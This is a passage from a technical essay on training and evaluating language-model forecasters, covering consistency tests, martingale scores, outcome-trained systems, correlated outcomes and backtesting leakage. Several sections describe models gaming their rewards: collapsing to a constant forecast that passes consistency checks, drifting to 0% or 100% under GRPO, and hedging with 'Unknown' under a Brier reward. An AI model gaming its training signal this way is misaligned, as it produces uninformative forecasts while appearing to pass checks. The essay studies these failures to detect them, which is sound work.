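| 99% | 30% | 0.686 | 0.010 |

The difference between the last two columns is (2c − 1)(c − b), where c is the constant and b is the base rate. It is zero when the constant is either the base rate or 50%. Given outcomes, the test therefore detects confident collapse, but it misses both of these common forms of hedged collapse.

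It can detect a collapse that is only partly complete. In the earlier example with two states, the correct forecast is 50% today, then 90% in state a or 10% in state b. If a consistency loss with gradients into both forecasts shrinks tomorrow's forecasts toward 50%, the squared revisions change as follows:

| Tomorrow's forecasts in a and b | Average squared revisions, outcome included | Required |
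|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.54 and 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The shortfall is greatest halfway through the collapse and disappears once the collapse is complete, so a developer who ran the test only at the end of training would find nothing wrong.

Real forecasters do worse on this test than someone who always says 50%. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. These people were reacting to news, though somewhat too strongly, so their forecasts could be far more useful than a constant 50%.

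### Correlated revisions and comparisons across horizons

Economists call successive forecasts of the same event "fixed-event forecasts". Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed testing whether each revision is uncorrelated with earlier ones. If forecasters who raised their estimate last month tend to raise it again this month, they are taking in news too slowly. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation.

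This test needs no outcomes, and it would detect the smoothing that occurs when gradients flow into both forecasts. In the earlier example, one piece of good news caused a series of upward revisions of about three points each. But a constant forecast has no revisions, so there is no correlation to calculate, and the collapsed model passes if a program records the missing value as zero.

A single question rarely has enough forecast revisions for a reliable test. In *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, Clements (1997) pooled revisions across events to make the test more powerful. The same approach would suit a language model that can forecast each of thousands of questions on several dates.

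Patton and Timmermann (2012), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, derive further tests that compare forecasts of the same event made at different times. As an event approaches, a good forecaster's errors should not grow, and the forecasts should vary across events at least as much as they did earlier. On average, an August election forecast should therefore be closer to the base rate than an October one. Some of these tests need no outcomes because they use the last forecast in place of the result. Patton and Timmermann developed them for economic data that are missing or later revised. When they applied their tests to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of growth and inflation, they found departures from rationality that conventional regressions often missed.

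The next table shows how constant forecasts do on the tests over time, for events that happen half the time.

| Test | Needs outcomes | Constant 50% | Constant 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared revisions equal the fall in p(1 − p), forecasts only | no | passes | passes |
| The same, with the outcome as the last forecast | yes | passes | fails |
| Revisions are uncorrelated with earlier revisions | no | nothing to correlate | nothing to correlate |
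| Variance of forecasts does not fall as the event approaches | no | passes | passes |
| Average squared error does not rise as the event approaches | yes | passes | passes |
| Variance of a revision is at most twice its covariance with the outcome | yes | passes | passes |
| Average forecast equals the base rate | yes | passes | fails |

Both constants pass four of the seven tests, including two that use outcomes, and would pass a fifth if developers counted the absence of revisions as zero correlation. They meet the inequalities with equality because a constant's variance is zero at every horizon and its average error never changes.

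Patton and Timmermann point out that the inequalities on errors become strict if relevant information arrives as the event approaches. Developers who know that such information has arrived can therefore require the variance of the forecasts to rise, which rules out a constant forecast. But another model could still pass without knowing anything about the event. Patton and Timmermann give the example of perfectly rational forecasts of an artificial series unconnected to the real one. Similarly, a language model could carefully forecast an election in an imaginary country and revise its forecast sensibly, and tests that use no outcomes couldn't distinguish this from a forecast of the real election.

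### Martingale tests on language models

The Martingale Score of He and colleagues measures whether a model's starting probability predicts its revision. It is the slope of a regression of the revision on the starting probability:

M = Cov(starting probability, revision) / Var(starting probability)

A score of 0.04 means that a starting probability ten percentage points higher goes with a revision 0.4 points more upward. He et al. had a second model read the reasoning of six language models and estimate the probability implied at each step. When the models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, so their reasoning tended to reinforce their starting estimates. On forecasting questions, set-ups with scores near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, which is what a constant forecast of 50% would get, and set-ups with scores around 0.04 did worse than that constant forecast.

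The score is undefined for a constant forecaster, because the variance in the denominator is zero. A real collapsed model would probably give slightly different answers each time. If it answers 50% plus independent random noise on every date, a high first answer usually falls back toward 50%, and the score is close to −1, which would be easy to notice. But if the model gives each question its own arbitrary probability and never revises it, the score is exactly zero. He and colleagues suggest turning the score into a training objective, which would reward this second pattern.

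Noise also complicates tests of models that have not collapsed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both this score and the Augenblick–Rabin test to language-model agents, with corrections for noise. A random error in one forecast shifts the revisions before and after it in opposite directions, so a model can appear to reverse itself. The correction for this is to predict each revision partly from an earlier forecast with a separate random error.

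Some tests check directly whether a model responds to news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares how a model revises its forecast after a news item with how human forecasters revised theirs. A constant forecast would fail whenever the humans changed theirs, and researchers can detect this without waiting for the outcome. But because the test uses human forecasts in place of outcomes, a model could also fail by being right when the humans were wrong.

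A model can also respond strongly to evidence and still be inaccurate. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models received up to 16 pieces of evidence about scientific hypotheses. Every model finished with more probability on the right answer than it started with, but the one whose forecasts moved most, a version of Qwen3, had the worst Brier score.

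### Detecting collapse during training

Developers can measure how much a model's forecasts vary across questions without waiting for outcomes. They could put the same few hundred varied questions to the model throughout training and record the standard deviation of its answers. If the standard deviation falls toward zero while the consistency loss also falls, the model is probably collapsing toward a single forecast, such as 50% or 99%. They should also measure the spread within each topic. A model that gives 90% to every election question and 10% to every treaty question has a large spread overall but has collapsed within both topics.

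A moderate fall in the spread of forecasts is harder to interpret because it can be an improvement. An overconfident model that answers 90% or 10% when the evidence supports only 60% or 40% should move its forecasts toward 50% as it learns. Questions with several alternatives can expose some uninformative forecasts, since a model that always answers 50% gives three rival candidates a total of 150%. But a model could pass this test by giving each candidate a third, which requires knowing only how many candidates there are.

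Without outcomes, developers also can't tell whether forecasts vary in the right way. The earlier model that based its answers on the number of letters in the question passes the tests of consistency over time that use no outcomes, except any that require forecasts to respond to news.

Very few outcomes are needed to detect confident errors. If a model gives 99% to ten unrelated questions and its forecasts are accurate, the chance that two or more resolve "no" is about 0.4%. If the true base rate is 30%, about seven of the ten will resolve "no".

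Poor discrimination can take many more resolved questions to detect. Suppose a model gives 35% to half of its questions and 25% to the other half, and the two groups do resolve "yes" at those rates. Developers need about 660 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the groups differ at the usual 5% significance level. With fewer, they could easily mistake this modest but real skill for hedged collapse at 30%. If the groups instead resolve "yes" 60% and 10% of the time, 100 questions are more than enough.

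The real outcomes used to test a model should come from the forecast horizons that matter to its developers. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares language models with prediction markets at different times before questions resolved. Some models beat the market at longer horizons, but the market was more accurate close to resolution because it reflected breaking news faster. Testing only early or only late forecasts would have missed one of these results.

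## Forecasting models trained on resolved questions: how many outcomes they used

Since early 2025, several groups have trained language models to forecast real events using only actual outcomes as training targets. Their training sets range from about 2,000 to 110,000 resolved questions.

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained two models with 14 billion parameters each on 9,427 Polymarket questions. They gave each model news from two weeks before each question resolved, sampled two different forecasts, and trained the model to prefer the one closer to the outcome. On 2,300 later questions, the Brier score fell from 0.221 to 0.200 for Phi-4 and from 0.212 to 0.197 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

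Turtel and colleagues also trained a control version of each model on randomly assigned preferences. The Phi-4 control scored 0.214, so about a third of Phi-4's improvement did not come from outcomes. They suspect that this control learned from the news articles in the training text. The DeepSeek control did not improve.

A few months later, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, rewarded DeepSeek-R1 14B directly with the negative Brier score. They used 10,000 Polymarket questions and drew each forecast date at random from the period when the market was open. The Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.199. Adding 100,000 automatically generated questions and combining seven forecasts for each test question lowered it to 0.190. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151.

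Later systems vary the recipe:

- Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, generated 5,120 questions from news articles and used the log score as the reward.
- OpenForecaster, the model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, learned from 52,183 questions with short written answers, such as a name, and 2,000 yes-no questions. News in its prompts stopped a month before each question resolved.
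- Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, used about 10,000 generated questions to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, as it explains in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.
- Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model run its own searches during training, on 2,113 Polymarket questions.

| Study | Resolved questions | Time from forecast to resolution | Reward | Brier score before and after |
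|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, February 2025 | 9,427 | about 14 days | preference for the closer of two forecasts | 0.212 → 0.197 (DeepSeek) |
| Turtel and colleagues, May 2025 | 10,000 | random date while the market was open | Brier | 0.215 → 0.199 |
| the same, with generated questions | 110,000 | varied | Brier | 0.215 → 0.190 |
| OpenForecaster, December 2025 | 54,183 | news ends a month before | accuracy plus Brier | uses another scale |
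| Turtel and colleagues, January 2026 | 5,120 | days to several weeks | log score | 0.247 → 0.179 |
| Mantic, March 2026 | about 10,000 | varied, between August 2024 and December 2025 | Brier | uses another scale |
| Afifi and colleagues, October 2026 | 2,113 | 7 to 90 days | Brier | 0.254 after training |

The rows differ in model, question source and base rate, so they do not show how accuracy depends on the number of outcomes. Qwen3-32B improved the most, with one of the smallest training sets. Its score began at 0.247, barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, and its average calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Better calibration probably accounts for much of its improvement.

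### More questions, or better ones

The OpenForecaster paper reports the clearest test of how the number of training questions affects forecasting. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy and Brier score both kept improving as it was trained on larger subsets of the paper's questions, with no sign of a plateau at around 50,000.

The quality of the questions mattered at least as much as their number. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first round of checks contained the answer in their own text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse. Removing the leaked answers made training useful, and 10,000 questions that had passed every filter worked better than 30,000 that had passed only the filter for leaked answers.

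The kind of question mattered too. The developers scored written answers on a scale where zero means no information and higher is better. Training on 20,000 yes-no questions raised this score only from −0.009 to 0.004, while training on 20,000 written-answer questions raised it to 0.086. Yes-no outcomes therefore did little to improve written answers. This resembles the earlier example of weather and treaty questions, except that here the two kinds of question differed in format and source as well as subject.

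The other evidence on the number of questions is weaker. In the May 2025 study, going from 10,000 questions to 110,000 improved the score by 0.009, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and combining seven forecasts may explain some of the difference. Mantic kept training after its model reached its best score and saw no further gain. The material in the prompt made a large difference to Mantic's results, as training raised the model's score by about 7 points with Mantic's research and forecasting tools and by 3 points without them.

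### Drift toward certainty and retreat to "Unknown"

Models trained on outcome rewards can still give uninformative forecasts, although the most common failure in these studies was overconfidence. In the May 2025 study, 39% of forecasts from a model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. GRPO samples several forecasts for one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues attribute the extreme forecasts to this division.

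Suppose an event has a true 90% chance, and the model samples forecasts of 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast has a Brier score better by 0.01. If it does not, the score is worse by 0.19. The 90% forecast therefore scores better on average. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so the update pushes the model toward 100% nine times in ten and away from it, equally strongly, one time in ten. Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were extreme.

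The preference method of February 2025 has a similar flaw. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecast of 70% is closer to the outcome than a forecast of 60% whenever the event happens, which is most of the time. The trained DeepSeek model made more near-perfect forecasts, with a Brier score below 0.05 on 33% of questions, up from 23% before training, but it also made slightly more very bad ones.

Repeating questions can add to the problem. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, because by a second pass it would already have learned how the events turned out. OpenForecaster's developers still trained on their data five times.

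OpenForecaster also provides the clearest sign of hedging. When the reward was the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero in about 40% of samples, because an answer that is unlikely to be right earns barely more than "Unknown". The model names an answer and gives a probability q that it is right, earning 1 − (1 − q)² if it is and −q² if it isn't. If the answer has a 5% chance of being right, the best q is 5%, which earns 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, while "Unknown" at 0% earns zero. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer raises the average for that guess to 0.0525, and with this change "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples.

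For yes-no questions, the corresponding failure would be to forecast the base rate every time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, warns that outcome-only rewards may encourage this under some training set-ups. Mantic's results suggest that it is avoidable. On Mantic's scale, a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. A constant forecast at the previous tournament's base rate, 18.8%, scores 22.3, while the trained model improved from 38.6 to 45.8.

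Afifi and colleagues report a less reassuring result. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, but the final Brier score of 0.254 was slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, and Claude Opus 4.5 did no better, at 0.256. But the market scored 0.189, so the model failed to find or use some of the available information.

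### Why the raw count overstates the evidence

Resolved questions are plentiful (Li and colleagues drew their sample from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets), but many depend on the same few events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions asked in September 2024 about US politics and economics in 2025, many of which depended on who won the presidential election. A forecaster who assumed the right winner would do well on all of them, and training on such questions can reward a model for the same lucky assumption.

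The effective sample size measures how much information correlated outcomes contain. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. Suppose either party is equally likely to win, and there are 1,000 questions worded so that each has a 60% chance of "yes" under one winner and 40% under the other. Each outcome has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The election moves every probability 0.1 above or below its average of 0.5, so any two outcomes have a covariance of 0.1² = 0.01. The correlation is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, which looks negligible. Yet the effective sample size is 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.04), or about 24.

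Adding questions about the same election barely helps, because questions with a correlation (ρ) of 0.04 have an effective sample size of at most 1/ρ, or 25, however many there are. The number of separate events matters most. The table divides 10,000 questions into equal groups, with this correlation within each group and none between groups.

| Arrangement of 10,000 questions | Effective sample size |
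|---|---|
| all independent | 10,000 |
| 1,000 groups of 10 | 7,353 |
| 100 groups of 100 | 2,016 |
| 10 groups of 1,000 | 244 |
| one group | 25 |

These figures apply to averages, such as a base rate or the error of a set of forecasts. Comparisons within a group are less affected, because in this example the election shifts all the probabilities in the same direction. A thousand election-related questions could therefore teach a model which events are more likely than others, while providing little evidence about how high its probabilities should be.

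Several of the training sets come from short periods. All the questions in the February 2025 study resolved between July and mid-December 2024, and the forecasts in *Future-as-Label* date from July 2024 to January 2025. Both periods include the 2024 US election.

The problem is worse at long horizons because the questions overlap more in time. Ten thousand one-week questions can be spread over a hundred weeks, but ten thousand one-year questions asked in the same month cover the same year, with the same wars, recessions and elections. One-year questions asked a month later still share eleven months with the first set.

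### Backtesting and leakage

Backtesting lets developers score a forecast on a one-year question without waiting a year. They give the model a past question, restrict it to information available at the time, and immediately compare its forecast with the known outcome. All the systems in the table learned from past questions this way.

The outcome must not be in the model's training data, so the longest possible horizon is roughly the time since that data ended. In December 2026, a model whose training data ends in June 2024 can be trained on questions that took up to two and a half years to resolve. A ten-year question would need a model with no training data from after 2016. Lee and colleagues point out that older models offer more usable history but forecast less well. They add that training only on the period since the cutoff could teach a model patterns specific to that period, such as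 those of an economic boom.

The main flaw of backtesting is leakage, in which later information reaches the model. Paleka and colleagues describe three routes:

- The choice of questions. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a developer in 2025 includes only questions that have resolved. The answer must be "no", because a "yes" could not have come before 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of one dataset and 10% of another gave answers away through their resolution dates.
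- Search. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Pages may also change after their stated date.
- The model's own memory. Stated knowledge cutoffs are approximate. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 seemed to know about a meeting in November once its instructions gave a later cutoff.

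Selection bias is a particular danger with long-range questions. If developers in 2026 collect questions of the form "Will this happen before 2036?", the only ones with outcomes will be those where the event has already happened. A model trained on them would learn that long-range questions resolve "yes". Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which any possible answer could have been confirmed by now.

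Even partial leakage has a large effect on scores. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a shift from the leak-free forecast toward the outcome. If the leak-free forecast is 60% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.16. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 80%, lowers the score to 0.04, which achieves 75% of the improvement that knowing the outcome would bring.

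The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check cannot distinguish leakage from legitimate knowledge, because a model also knows more about the world near its cutoff. Four of five leading models failed a version of the check on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one whose knowledge ends earlier. Using such methods, they found no significant leakage at the boundaries they tested in five models that the usual check would have flagged.

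Training also leaks later news into forecasts. Suppose a model trains on questions that resolved up to October, and then on a question asked in January about an election in November. Its weights now contain news from October, so the nominal ten-month forecast is closer to a one-month forecast. Paleka and colleagues warn that sorting questions by date does not solve this, because the model then learns only to forecast over short horizons. OpenForecaster's developers found no notable difference between sorted and shuffled training, but they did not compare the two at different horizons. Backtested one-year questions may therefore give a model much less practice at one-year forecasting than their dates suggest.

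### From short horizons to long ones

None of these studies trained a model only on short-range questions and then scored it on long-range ones. *Future-as-Label* mixed horizons of days and weeks within each batch, and Afifi and colleagues mixed horizons of up to 90 days, so neither experiment isolates how short-range questions affected long-range forecasts.

OpenForecaster comes closest. The questions in its ten consistency checks resolve as late as 2028, and training reduced average violations, measured by guaranteed profit, by 15%. Those questions have no outcomes yet, so the result is weak evidence about accuracy, especially as a constant forecast passes most of the checks. Accuracy and Brier scores also gradually worsened from May to August 2025, as events moved further from the end of the training data, but the trained models still beat their untrained versions in each month. This is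 mild evidence that the benefit lasts for a few months after training ends. However, the model could read news up to a month before each event, so it was not forecasting four months ahead.

Existing data could be used to test directly how much training on short-range outcomes helps with long-range forecasts. Mantic's questions span 17 months, so developers could train one model on questions that resolved within 30 days and another on an equal number with horizons of up to a year, then test both on year-long questions from a later period. The later period would contain few independent events, so a small difference would be hard to detect.

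### Market prices and later forecasts as targets

None of these systems combines outcomes with the model's own later forecasts or with later market prices. Xu and colleagues list forecasters trained on outcomes and on market prices, but none trained on self-generated targets. Lee and colleagues proposed using later forecasts and later market prices as targets, but didn't train a model on either.

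The closest mixture uses the market price on the forecast date. According to Lee and colleagues, Halawi and colleagues accepted a model's forecast as a correct training example if it was within 15 percentage points of the market price, in the direction of the outcome. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% was accepted. This limit keeps one surprising outcome from pushing the model to an extreme forecast, but still lets the outcome determine the direction in which the model should depart from the market.

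*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) trained small models to match current prices, using no outcomes, on the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model came closer to the market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Training on resolved questions worked less well, but it also used different questions and a different source of information. The successful models were scored against prices too, so the result shows that they learned to imitate the market and would copy any errors it makes.

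Levy also tested how much the noise in single outcomes matters. He took maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. He then trained a model on either the answer or a single random "yes" or "no" drawn with that probability. In one run, training on random outcomes worked almost as well as training on the exact answers. In another, with different random draws, the results were closer to those of a model rewarded only for correct formatting. Two runs are too few to measure how much the noise harms training, but they show why one might prefer a target that is already a probability.

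Other developers avoid waiting for outcomes by having a second model grade the forecasts. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains its forecasters on scores that GLM-5.2 assigns using a rubric. This resembles Arun's opening example, where a judge's approval of long-range forecasts led to polished but wrong answers.

*FutureWorld* (2026) is a live training environment in which models research open questions and receive a reward once the real outcome is known. It is a more promising setting for self-generated targets because developers could ask the model each question again while waiting for the outcome, and train it to move its earlier answer toward the later one.
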